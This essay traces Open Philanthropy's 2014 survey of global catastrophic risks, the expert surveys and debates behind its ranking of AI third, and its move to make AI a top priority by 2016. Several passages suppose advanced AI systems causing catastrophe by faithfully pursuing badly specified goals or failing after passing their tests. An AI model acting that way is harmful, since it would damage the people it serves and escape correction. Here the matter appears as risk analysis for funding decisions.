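# Open Philanthropy's 2014 survey of global catastrophic risks and its later change of mind about AI

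## How the 2014 survey was made and what it ranked

In June 2014 Alexander Berger, a senior research analyst at the American charity evaluator GiveWell, published Open Philanthropy's survey of disasters that could set humanity back permanently. He wanted to know which ones a large donor should try to prevent. He ranked biosecurity first, research on artificially cooling the climate second and, with considerable doubt, artificial intelligence third. Two years later Open Philanthropy planned to give AI more senior staff time than any other cause.

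The funder was a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky had founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had founded Good Ventures in 2011 to give away their fortune. From late 2011 the two organisations worked together as GiveWell Labs, looking for causes where large sums might do an unusual amount of good. In August 2014, two months after the survey, Karnofsky (2014) announced a new name in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*. It was then only a brand, and the staff still worked for GiveWell or Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Berger is now its chief executive.

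Berger was working towards a deadline. GiveWell's plan for the year set a "stretch goal", which it thought it might well miss, of committing to causes in US policy and global catastrophic risks by the end of 2014 (GiveWell 2014). A commitment would probably mean at least one person spending much of their time on the cause for several years, with $5-30 million a year to give away. GiveWell expected to commit to one to three causes in each category, so a risk ranked below third was unlikely to get that much money.

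### The definition and the three tests

In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014) defined a global catastrophic risk as one that could change "the very long-term trajectory of humanity in a less favorable direction". He included outcomes ranging from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to the end of industrial civilization and extinction. In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Beckstead (2015) noted that some specialists reserve the term for events that kill a large share of the world's population and call extinction an "existential" risk. The funder's definition is based on lasting damage and sets no threshold of deaths. Beckstead defended this by arguing that nobody knows whether civilization would fully recover from losing hundreds of millions of people.

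Berger then applied the funder's three tests for a cause. Karnofsky gave the fullest account of them from that time in a companion post of May 2014, *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*. Importance is how much good a small, medium or large victory would do. Tractability is how likely such a victory is. Crowdedness, which the funder now calls neglectedness, is how much of the existing effort already goes towards the same goal, and where the gaps are. Karnofsky acknowledged that the tests were coarse. He thought GiveWell could only sort issues by importance into enormous, reasonable and minor, and with limited confidence. He therefore favoured causes that clearly stood out on one test and compared well on the other two with causes that stood out similarly.

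Global catastrophic risks fit that pattern well. On importance, Berger conceded that natural disasters of this size are so rare that they might cause only hundreds or thousands of expected deaths a year. The case for importance rested on new technologies, which could make catastrophe far more likely, and on the weight one gives to future generations. On crowdedness, he argued that insurers and governments have little reason to act, because most of the benefit goes to people not yet born, who cannot hold anyone to account, and the rest is spread thinly over everyone alive. Tractability was the weak point. Humanity has almost no practice with such events and may have to get its response right the first time, and a donor would see few signs of whether the money had helped. Berger tentatively concluded that the strong scores on importance and crowdedness outweighed the weak one on tractability.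 Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* says the funder now gives importance significantly more weight than it did a decade ago, and tractability somewhat less.

### What the staff had studied

By June 2014 GiveWell had published shallow investigations of seven risks: climate change, asteroids, large volcanic eruptions, nuclear weapons, antibiotic resistance, biosecurity and geomagnetic storms (disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field that begin with eruptions on the sun). A shallow investigation was a brief look within a fixed amount of time. It typically involved one to three conversations, according to GiveWell's *Geoengineering research* (2013), whereas a medium-depth investigation involved talking to enough people to map the field. GiveWell had investigated geoengineering at medium depth, and its staff had continued holding conversations about biosecurity after the first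 write-up. It had not yet published a write-up on AI, but one was on the way. Beckstead was looking into disaster shelters on commission, and nobody had started on nanotechnology, the ecological side of synthetic biology or the governance of emerging technology generally.

So the two top-ranked risks were also the two that the staff knew best. Berger acknowledged that their search had been uneven. They had picked topics because they suspected other donors were overlooking them or because someone in their network had brought them up.

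For a view across all the risks, they consulted people who compare them professionally, and published notes from conversations with two of them, Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Berger observed that most such people had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can with given resources and takes a strong interest in these risks. GiveWell also had strong ties to the movement. In the conversation that GiveWell (2014) drew on for its overview of the risks, Shulman warned that the literature is biased because people who think the risks are large are the most likely to write about them.

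### Why natural risks came out lower

The survey first separated natural risks from human-made ones, and Berger gave a general argument for doing so before turning to cases. *Homo sapiens* is several hundred thousand years old. If natural hazards had given the species a 10 percent chance of dying out in every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving 300,000 years would have been 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. A natural risk that high is therefore hard to reconcile with humanity's survival.

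The argument is stronger than the 4 percent figure suggests, because a 10 percent risk per 10,000 years is only about 0.1 percent per century. At 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving 3,000 centuries would be 0.99^3000, or roughly one in twelve trillion. The record therefore seems to rule out natural extinction risks as large as those Berger thought plausible for human-made catastrophes.

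Berger acknowledged in passing that this estimate is subject to anthropic bias, because nobody can observe a history in which their own species died out. Even if the true risk had been much higher, anyone left to make the estimate would still look back on an unbroken record of survival, so that record is weaker evidence of low risk than it appears. GiveWell's overview contains another rough estimate, based on the fossil record. Five mass extinctions in some 540 million years is about one per 100 million years, or one in a million per century, and GiveWell could believe a figure ten or a hundred times higher or lower. This estimate only partly avoids anthropic bias, because our own ancestors had to survive all five extinctions.

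The calculation has two further limits that matter for the ranking. It covers only extinction, while Berger's definition also included lesser disasters, which early humans could have survived many times without affecting the result. It also sets an upper limit on natural risk but doesn't measure human-made risk. Atomic weapons and biotechnology are only decades old, so humanity's long history is not evidence that they are either safe or dangerous. GiveWell described its belief that new technology was the larger threat as a guess made "with very limited confidence".

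Berger did not rest on the general argument alone. He checked it against the natural hazards that the staff had looked into.

The figures were clearest for asteroids. A 2010 report by the US National Research Council put the yearly chance of an impact that might cause a global catastrophe at one in 700,000, or one in 7,000 per century. NASA had already tracked 93 percent of the asteroids large enough to do this, and none was on course to hit the Earth in the next few centuries. The untracked 7 percent left a risk of about one in 100,000 per century. The same report estimated the remaining toll at 91 expected deaths a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013). Comets might add a similar amount of risk and are harder to spot. Berger judged the field tractable but comparatively crowded, since NASA and a private foundation were already working on it.

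Volcanoes were more worrying and less well understood. Berger thought that eruptions large enough to cause major crop failures came no more than once in 10,000 years, which makes the chance in the next century less than 1 percent. That estimate depends on what counts as "major". Coefficient Giving's *Large Volcanic Eruptions* (2013) reports that the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia probably ruined crops as far away as New England, and that eruptions of that size come every few hundred years. Berger's figure fits eruptions one size larger on the scale volcanologists use. He marked volcanoes down mainly on tractability, because nobody can prevent an eruption and forecasts are poor.

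Humanity's long record of survival is little help in judging the risk from geomagnetic storms. A storm in 1859, about twice as strong as the one that blacked out most of Québec in 1989, did no major damage because there was hardly any electrical equipment at the time. Berger allowed that modern dependence on infrastructure could make some natural risks new. John Kappenman, a consultant, held that a storm expected once in 200 years could black out the world for years. If he were right, the chance of such a blackout would be near 40 percent per century, far above anything else on the list. Berger contrasted this with a model in which about a tenth of Americans lost power for between two weeks and two years. That is close to an estimate by the insurance market Lloyd's of London, reported by PropertyCasualty360 (2014), of up to 40 million people without power for 16 days to two years. According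 to Coefficient Giving's *Geomagnetic Storms*, the US Department of Homeland Security had noticed that the more extreme estimates all came from Kappenman. David Roodman, who studied the question for Open Philanthropy in 2015, concluded that the best-known studies had exaggerated the risk, though he still thought it deserved more attention.

Berger also listed antibiotic resistance here, and dismissed it as a threat to civilization in a sentence: people managed without antibiotics until about 1940.

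### Why nuclear weapons and most climate work dropped out

Berger sorted the human-made risks by how much philanthropic money they already received. His impression was that US foundations and donors were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. He knew of no other global catastrophic risk that drew more than single-digit millions from philanthropy. He said nuclear weapons matched his three finalists in their potential for extreme harm, but he ranked them lower because the field was more crowded with funders.

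This is the most debatable step in the survey. The nuclear figure was about $31 million a year between 2010 and 2012, according to a consultants' report cited in GiveWell's *Nuclear security*, and most of it came from the five largest funders. That is a modest sum for a risk of this size. Berger also counted biosecurity as uncrowded, although the US government was spending billions on it. He argued that governments and foundations respond to different incentives, and that a little philanthropic money might steer a lot of public money. The same could be true of nuclear policy, and Berger left open whether its funding had important gaps.

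### The cases for biosecurity and geoengineering

Berger used "biosecurity" to cover pandemics, bioterrorism, biological weapons and "dual use" research, meaning legitimate science that could also do great harm. The field was appealing because one programme could address both the plainly real threat of natural pandemics and the longer-term risk that biotechnology would produce something worse. Natural pandemics, especially influenza, were probably the greatest danger at the time; the 1918 flu had killed about 50 million people. GiveWell's *Biosecurity* (2014) points to a controversy over experiments to make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between ferrets, which labs use as stand-ins for humans. By 2011, H5N1 had killed 331 of the 565 people known to have caught it.

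The US government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, according to Berger. The investigation behind that figure gives $5.6 billion, with less than a tenth going to programmes devoted solely to biosecurity. Foundations spent little. The Sloan Foundation put $44 million into the subject between 2000 and 2010 and then stopped, and the Skoll Global Threats Fund, the only US foundation Berger knew to be active, spent roughly $1.5 million in 2011. Many of the people GiveWell spoke to thought the country was badly prepared. It was still unclear what a new donor should fund, and GiveWell had found no systematic estimate of how large the risks were.

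Geoengineering means large-scale intervention in the climate, and the survey dealt with the solar kind, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Berger saw two reasons to study it. If climate change turned out far worse than expected, it might be a cheap and fast response, though a distant second best to cutting emissions now. It might also be cheap enough for a single small country to try, which could lead to conflict, so rules for its use were worth working out in advance. By a rough estimate, the world was spending only about $10 million a year on the research, mostly from governments. *Global funding for geoengineering research*, a message to an online discussion group, explains that the estimate added other known projects to an existing list of publicly funded ones, and left out several programmes for lack of data. The field has grown since. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's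 *Who Funds and Who Pays* (2026) traced over $60 million in funding in 2025, which included advocacy as well as research.

The objection was that research might do harm, by making a risky intervention more likely or by weakening the will to cut emissions. Some of GiveWell's own experts shared this concern in 2013, and GiveWell wrote then that it was extremely wary of any field whose insiders were lukewarm about a new funder. Eight months later, Berger thought it relatively unlikely that research would undermine emissions cuts. He added that the aim was better information, which could count against using the technology as easily as for it. That is a fair answer for a funder with no preference about the findings, but it does not resolve the other difficulty GiveWell had raised in 2013, that the research would be useful only if the climate went badly wrong decades later and early work still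 mattered by then.

### What the order meant

Berger named three features that seemed to set apart biosecurity, geoengineering and, pending more study, AI. They had more potential for the most extreme direct harm than the other risks examined, except nuclear weapons. The chance of such harm in the next 50 to 100 years was very hard to quantify but might be 1 percent or more. Philanthropists gave them very little attention.

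This comparison depends heavily on the 1 percent figure, which is a thousand times Berger's figure for asteroids. Berger's figure comes from counting objects in the sky, but the staff did not calculate the 1 percent. It is better read as meaning that they could not rule such a risk out. The estimate for volcanoes, something under 1 percent, was not obviously much lower.

Berger listed the three in the order he would choose them "if I had to pick today", but warned that colleagues might disagree and that he did not have high confidence in the set. GiveWell had not decided how many causes to take on. For biosecurity and geoengineering, Berger had in mind a deeper investigation and a public declaration of interest in funding. The first investigation of AI was still in progress, though he thought it could be valuable to support a rigorous public assessment of the risk by credible AI researchers.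 He was not sure that AI belonged above some of the risks he had left out. Karnofsky was more optimistic about AI as a cause, and said so in a note in the same post. AI still made the final three ahead of nuclear weapons, volcanoes and solar storms, all of which GiveWell had already written up.

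## Why AI came third in 2014, and who disagreed

AI was the finalist that GiveWell's staff had studied least, and they disagreed about it. Berger thought machines might outperform people in nearly every intellectual field within decades, although he doubted that anyone could forecast this with confidence. He listed lost jobs, accidents, crime and "extremely powerful autonomous agents" (AI systems that act on their own to reach goals) as dangers, but he thought only the agents might cause a global catastrophe.

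### Berger's case for caution

Berger had the impression that most academic AI researchers did not see the rapid development of such agents as a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them. These researchers did think some nearer dangers were worth preparing for, such as accidents in crucial systems and crimes committed with AI. But Berger did not think these dangers could change humanity's long-term course, so they raised his interest only a little.

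There are good reasons for this position. A generalist funder has little means of checking arguments about machines that nobody has built. GiveWell's staff were also likely to hear the alarming side of the argument often, because GiveWell's followers took a strong interest in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation devoted to AI risk. And people who build AI systems know practical limits that outsiders miss. For example, in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), Dietterich, of Oregon State University, told Berger that he saw no evidence that a runaway chain reaction of self-improvement was likely, partly because learning systems ran out of memory. CALO, a digital assistant he had worked on for the US military's research agency, filled its disks in about a week. But that limit came from the machines of the time, and more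 storage could change it.

Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was also unworried. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he thought advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. He considered computer viruses and privacy disputes more serious, and saw few incentives for researchers to build an AI that might threaten society.

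Deferring to experts makes sense only if they have looked into the question and are well placed to answer it. Dietterich himself doubted that AI researchers were well placed. He compared them to the developers of jet propulsion, who may have had no special insight into whether others would use it to break speed records or build bombers. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of a leading AI textbook, doubted that they had looked into the question. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he attributed his colleagues' lack of attention to the subject's link with science fiction, a habit of hearing warnings as attacks on the field, the pull of more immediate work, and the absence of a technical framework for studying the problem, none of which is a reason to think the risk is small.

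Berger kept AI on his list because he had not seen credible AI researchers publish a rigorous assessment supporting their lack of concern. Since well-qualified people were starting to worry, he thought such an assessment could be worth funding even if it proved the majority right. He guessed that AI would still get less money than biosecurity or geoengineering.

### What the AAAI panel had found

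The closest thing to such an assessment came from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, convened the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Dietterich and Mitchell. After several months of talks by email and phone, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the safety of modifying genes.

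The chairs' interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), supports Berger's summary. It described "overall skepticism" about large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. One subgroup wanted to tell the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes". But the panel agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some members wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion better and find out how likely it was.

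This falls well short of the assessment Berger wanted. The chairs gave no probabilities and did not explain why the scientists were confident. They called the report interim, and AAAI's page on the panel does not link to a final version. Dietterich told Berger that the meeting was interesting but produced few concrete results. Its main message was also open to interpretation. Russell took it to be that the technology was too far off to worry about yet, whereas the chairs had described doubt that the radical outcomes would happen at all.

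The panel's view was also five years old by the time Berger relied on it. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action". He wrote that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear, but that these researchers had no consensus on what to do.

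### Karnofsky's dissent

Karnofsky's note in Berger's post explained why he was more optimistic. He had been sceptical some years earlier, but now thought the stakes were large enough to justify work on AI even if the work had a fairly low chance of making a difference. He accepted that expert opinion was a reason to think little preparation was worthwhile yet, but argued that the work could still be a good bet even if the experts were right.

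He put no figure on "relatively low", and without one this reasoning could justify almost any long shot if the stakes were high enough. But he also thought the field was nearly empty. He knew of no well-funded, full-time effort, with substantial input from mainstream computer scientists, to work out how to prepare for major advances in AI. If nobody had made a serious attempt, the chance that a first one would find something useful might not be so low.

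Karnofsky wanted to know why so few people were working on the problem. The reason could be "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or "lack of action despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now". Researchers would be working on other things in either case, so their inaction did not show which explanation was right. Berger was right to defer to them if they had examined the danger and dismissed it, but not if they had never considered it. Karnofsky guessed that they had neglected it, and said that if so he hoped to make AI a priority.

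GiveWell's investigation of AI initially concentrated on this question. Open Philanthropy published the results in 2015 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Staff looked for sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for, and approached senior computer scientists, but found the arguments largely unconvincing. Many critics attacked the idea of conscious machines with hostile emotions, while the worry was about a system that does harm by faithfully pursuing a badly specified goal.

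That supports Karnofsky's guess, but not conclusively. Researchers seldom write careful rebuttals of ideas they find far-fetched, so one would expect few good published objections either way.

### Beckstead's challenge

In July 2014 Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, commented on Berger's post to question its account of expert opinion. He cited a survey by researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, who had written to the 100 most cited authors in AI and received 29 replies. The median respondent, he wrote, gave a 5 percent chance that AI would go from human level to superintelligence within two years, and a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would bring an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives 0.5 percent, which Beckstead considered a substantial risk. He thought the answers more likely implied a higher figure than a lower one.

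Berger replied that they mostly disagreed about words. He had meant that most researchers would call the probability "small", and he found it plausible that a majority would put it above 0.1%. He also trusted the AAAI panel, "for all its issues", more than a survey that 71 of 100 people had not answered.

Beckstead thought the dispute was about more than wording. Berger had offered the researchers' views as a reason to take AI less seriously, but Beckstead argued that most people new to the subject would take it more seriously if they heard a figure between 0.1 and 0.5 percent. He agreed that the panel was the more important evidence, but suspected that less worried people might have organised it, or that its report left out a sizeable minority. He thought the panellists might even have held views like those in the survey and described them as a "low likelihood".

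In his last reply, Berger said that people dislike giving odds of 1000 to 1 even on things they consider very unlikely. He said he would lower his estimate of the risk if most experts in a representative survey gave longer odds than that. He stood by his summary of expert opinion, but granted that it was compatible with probabilities that would justify concern if correct.

That was a large concession, because a risk of one in a thousand is a hundred times the figure Berger gave for asteroids over the next century. If "not a substantial risk" could include a risk that large, the researchers' attitude was a weak reason for ranking AI third.

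### What the survey can show

The survey's organisers, Müller and Bostrom, later published their results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which mostly supports Beckstead's figures. It confirms the 29 replies and the median of 5 percent for a two-year transition. The 10 percent figure does not appear; Beckstead was working from unpublished data, and the paper gives only means for that question. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 8 percent among the most cited authors and 18 percent across all four groups surveyed, which included people attending conferences on human-level AI.

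A few high answers can raise a mean considerably. If four of the 29 had said 50 percent and the other 25 had said 1 percent, the mean would still be about 8 percent. So the published figure does not show what a typical leading researcher thought, though it is hard to explain unless at least some of them were seriously worried.

The multiplication also has problems. Beckstead wanted the chance that a fast transition would happen and end in catastrophe, which for any one person is the chance of a fast transition multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if one happens. Müller and Bostrom didn't ask for the second number. They told respondents to assume that machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person would exist at some point, and then asked about the long-run effect on humanity, whether the next step was fast or slow. Someone who answered 5 percent to one question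 and 10 percent to the other could consistently put the combined risk anywhere from zero to 5 percent. Beckstead's 0.5 percent assumes that fast and slow transitions are equally dangerous. There is good reason to expect that figure to be too low, since many people who worry about fast transitions believe they are more dangerous.

Medians add another difficulty, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other. Suppose three people answered as follows:

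| | Fast transition | Catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Person B | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Person C | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Median | 5% | 10% | 0% |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.5 percent, but two of the three people think there is no such risk and the third puts it at 5 percent. The 0.5 percent is therefore a rough illustration, not the "median opinion" Beckstead called it.

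His other argument uses the survey's 8 percent figure directly, without multiplying it, as the chance that AI will eventually lead to disaster, by a fast or a slow route. The figure applies only if such machines arrive, but the median respondent in the most cited group put the chance of that at 90 percent by 2070, assuming no major disruption to science.

Berger's complaint about the response rate was fair. Müller and Bostrom followed up with 17 of the most cited authors who had not replied and got answers from two. They compared those answers with the rest only on when human-level machines would arrive, not on how dangerous they would be, and admitted that the sample was too small to judge confidently. They also quote a refusal from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a speaker at one of the surveyed conferences, who dismissed the questionnaire as biased and a waste of time. If others declined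 for the same reason, the replies overstate the field's concern.

Even so, the missing answers could matter only so much. If all 71 missing authors had put the chance of catastrophe at zero, the mean for the full hundred would drop from 8 to about 2.3 percent. The median would drop to zero, and Berger, who asked what a majority thought, would have had less reason to worry. It is doubtful that this is the right test when a sizeable minority of a field sees a serious danger.

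The panel and the survey overlapped, since Selman and Dietterich sat on the panel and also answered the questionnaire. In *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page of respondents' remarks, Selman called recent progress "both exciting and somewhat concerning", while Dietterich doubted that anyone would have an incentive to give such machines broad freedom to act. Later surveys reached many more researchers. Respondents to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave a 5 percent chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction.

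### Whether anything could be done yet

Beckstead and Berger argued about the size of the risk, but both thought there was better support for the claim that AI researchers saw little to do about it yet. This mattered as much to a funder as the size of the risk, because spending on even a large risk can be a poor use of money if nobody knows how to reduce it. Karnofsky's note was mainly about whether anyone knew how to reduce the risk from AI.

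Müller and Bostrom's survey did not ask respondents what would reduce the danger. The panel and the interviews give a more hopeful picture than Beckstead and Berger's agreement suggests. The panel had endorsed research on verifying complex systems. Mitchell thought the questions deserved at least a little thought. Dietterich said that grants would probably draw academics into safety research, though judging the proposals might be hard. He also said he would welcome a foundation's support for meetings between computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and economists. Russell had the most definite plan, suggesting a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen researchers to work out a technical framework. Publishing it and getting some useful results would take a few years, and government science agencies were unlikely to pay for research before then.

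These were modest proposals, and none came with evidence that it would make a future system safer. In its 2015 write-up, Open Philanthropy acknowledged the main reason for waiting, which was that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and people who understood them better might later do the important work and make early efforts redundant. It answered that powerful AI might come sooner, and that a mature research field could take years to build. Russell's plan illustrates the second point, since it needed private money and several years before a government programme could begin.

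## How AI became the top priority by 2016, and how the case has held up

Private money for AI safety arrived within a year of Berger's survey, but the first large gift did not come from Open Philanthropy. By October 2014, Berger had moved to US policy, and his colleague Howie Lempel was taking over the work on global catastrophic risks. *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (Karnofsky 2014) reported that biosecurity and geoengineering were still the leading candidates. Lempel was studying both in depth, while AI was one of several risks getting a quicker look.

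### The conference, the letter and Musk's gift

Staff soon paused even the quicker look to wait for an AI conference planned by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run group in Boston concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The conference took place in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Lempel went with Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student in computer science who advised the funder.

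After the conference, a large group of AI researchers signed an open letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) summarises the letter as calling for research into making AI "robust and beneficial" and saying that some of it could start at once. Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million to fund such research. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy described the conference as "a major update". The letter had persuaded staff that many people with relevant expertise saw real risks and thought it possible to prepare for them.

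The letter was weaker evidence than that suggests. A document linked from it listed loss of control among many other issues, and Open Philanthropy admitted in August 2015 that it did not know how far the signatories had loss of control in mind. It argued that the letter was a reason for concern either way, because the signatories either shared the worry or were failing to examine a danger they were best placed to assess. Refusals to sign or public disclaimers from leading researchers would have counted against concern, so the argument is less circular than it looks. But experts' failure to consider a danger does not show that it is real.

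In 2014, staff wanted to know whether computer scientists had good reasons for not worrying about AI. By March 2015 they considered AI "highly important and worthy of investment", but Musk's gift made them question what a second donor could add. He had given about eight times what MIRI raised in all of 2014.

AI stayed in the second group of priorities that March, with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and work that cut across several risks. Biosecurity came first. Staff thought it was the most threatening risk, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence", and most needed a full-time specialist because the field was large and complicated. They thought AI and geoengineering were such small fields that a specialist might find too little to fund.

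### The first grant

FLI spent Musk's money through an open competition for research grants. Nearly 300 teams applied for a total of almost $100 million, but only about $6 million was available. Lempel read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a researcher at Baidu's Silicon Valley lab and another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, and concluded that FLI would have to turn down promising work. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, and FLI funded 37 projects.

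That partly settled the question of crowding, but researchers will apply for most money on offer, and staff found fewer very strong proposals than FLI had led them to expect. Some strong teams from leading institutions also withdrew between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets had put them off, and that this was partly why the winners included little work on deep learning, the technique behind most of AI's recent progress.

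By September 2015 AI and biosecurity were the two main priorities. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015) explains that interest in AI risk was growing so fast that the field might need a full-time specialist after all. Staff took on Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition, to survey what a funder could do there. Open Philanthropy valued the cause partly because it was neglected, but growing interest could still strengthen the case for funding it if good uses for money were growing faster than the money, and the competition suggested that they were. GiveWell also thought it had spent too long on the FLI grant, at the expense of its search for a biosecurity specialist, so AI was taking up staff time before anyone had formally ranked it first.

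### What the funder was betting

In April 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that AI would be a major priority for the year. Dewey would work on it full-time, and Karnofsky and Beckstead would each give it significant time. The following month, Karnofsky called this a larger "bet" than Open Philanthropy was making on any other cause.

Karnofsky was betting senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. He hoped to recommend at least $10 million in grants for each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but set no target for AI, where few projects were ready to fund. He expected to have less capacity for choosing causes, and set no goal for scientific research that year, partly because AI was taking up the generalists' time. He planned to review the decision after about a year. In his 2017 talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*,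 Dewey still described AI as taking a lot of senior staff time.

### Importance and the 20-year estimate

Karnofsky set out his case in May 2016 under the funder's three tests. His argument for importance centered on transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could be transformative without matching people at everything. Systems would probably qualify if they could do the jobs that earned more than half the world's wages in 2016, at roughly the cost of employing people. So would systems that could do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that brought a change that large.

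In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 with "moderate robustness", and at least a 1 percent chance with "high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident the most thorough investigation possible would arrive at 10 percent or more, and highly confident it would arrive at 1 percent or more.

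Expert surveys were consistent with this. Among the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for a 10 percent chance of human-level machines was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky gave these answers little weight because he thought they were off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, three young machine learning researchers who were also his friends.

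Karnofsky thought that deep learning, with perhaps one to three more equally general advances, might lead to transformative AI. Deep learning had recently succeeded at very different tasks. In a well-known image recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, compared with 5.1 percent for a trained person. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Karnofsky's three advisers and three other early-career researchers listed the core problems that AI still had to solve. The list was not obviously long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, their own estimates of the chance of transformative AI came to 10 percent or more.

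Outsiders could not check this, because the list was unpublished, and Karnofsky said he did not expect the post to convince them. Six young researchers in an exciting field may also overrate its prospects. Still, he named findings that would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of problems. He also did not assign 10 percent to every striking possibility. He put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat over the same 20 years at no more than 5 percent.

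Half of the window has now passed, and forecasters disagree widely about the rest. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that is right, 10 percent by 2036 was a very cautious minimum. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported much later dates for when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) said 2047.

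Even the later dates are consistent with Karnofsky's estimate. Someone whose best guess is 2050 could easily put the chance of arrival by 2036 at 10 percent. The institute's milestone is also harder to reach in one way, since it covers every such occupation, though it leaves out most physical work. An uneventful 2036 wouldn't prove him wrong either, because things with a one-in-ten chance usually don't happen.

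### How transformative AI might go wrong

Karnofsky expected the effects of AI to be good on the whole, but Open Philanthropy worried mainly about two risks. The first, misuse risk, was that governments, terrorists or others seeking power would use AI, or technologies it helped create, to do vast and perhaps permanent damage. The second, accident risk, came from the system itself. Its makers might specify its goal badly, or it might fail to detect that circumstances had changed. Such faults might appear only in complicated real situations, after the system had passed its tests, and developers racing each other might not take the time to look for them.

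Berger had thought in 2014 that only autonomous agents could cause a global catastrophe, so giving misuse equal weight broadened the case considerably. Karnofsky put less emphasis on job losses because he expected them to come gradually, do less extreme damage and get more attention from others.

He did not estimate how likely either kind of catastrophe was, though his impression was that a catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely overall. This leaves the argument incomplete. If transformative AI had a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, and a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe if it arrived, the risk by 2036 would be 0.5 percent. For the risk to reach 1 percent, the rough level Berger had suggested for his finalists over 50 to 100 years, the chance of catastrophe after arrival would have to be 10 percent. If the chance of arrival were only 1 percent, the risk by 2036 could not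 exceed 1 percent even if catastrophe were certain to follow.

The urgency of the cause therefore depended on the 10 percent figure, the less secure of the two. Karnofsky acknowledged that without it, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but not such a high priority.

### Neglectedness

In 2016 many people were working on AI, but few on its dangers. Most of the organisations studying those dangers had links to effective altruism, and few of their staff were experienced machine learning researchers. Karnofsky wanted leading researchers to play the main role in the technical work, but thought their field gave them little incentive to do it. He also thought too few policy institutions were working out how governments and companies should respond if transformative AI came close. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory, and Karnofsky knew of no other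 private funder on the same scale.

The known budgets support his view. MIRI had raised about $1.2 million in 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute had about $1 million a year for all its subjects, and FLI was paying out roughly $2 million a year of Musk's money. Together, these come to a little over $4 million, less than a seventh of the $31 million a year that had led Berger to consider nuclear security crowded. The total excludes some new organisations and any spending on safety by companies. Karnofsky recognised that well-funded labs might end up doing everything he had in mind.

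### Whether early work could help

Karnofsky's main doubt had long been tractability. He had given weight to the argument that transformative AI would be built so differently from existing systems that early technical work would almost certainly be irrelevant.

He now saw two problems with it. If transformative AI came within 20 years, it would be more likely to resemble existing systems, so work on those systems would be more likely to apply to it. He had also learned about technical problems that seemed worth solving whenever transformative AI arrived.

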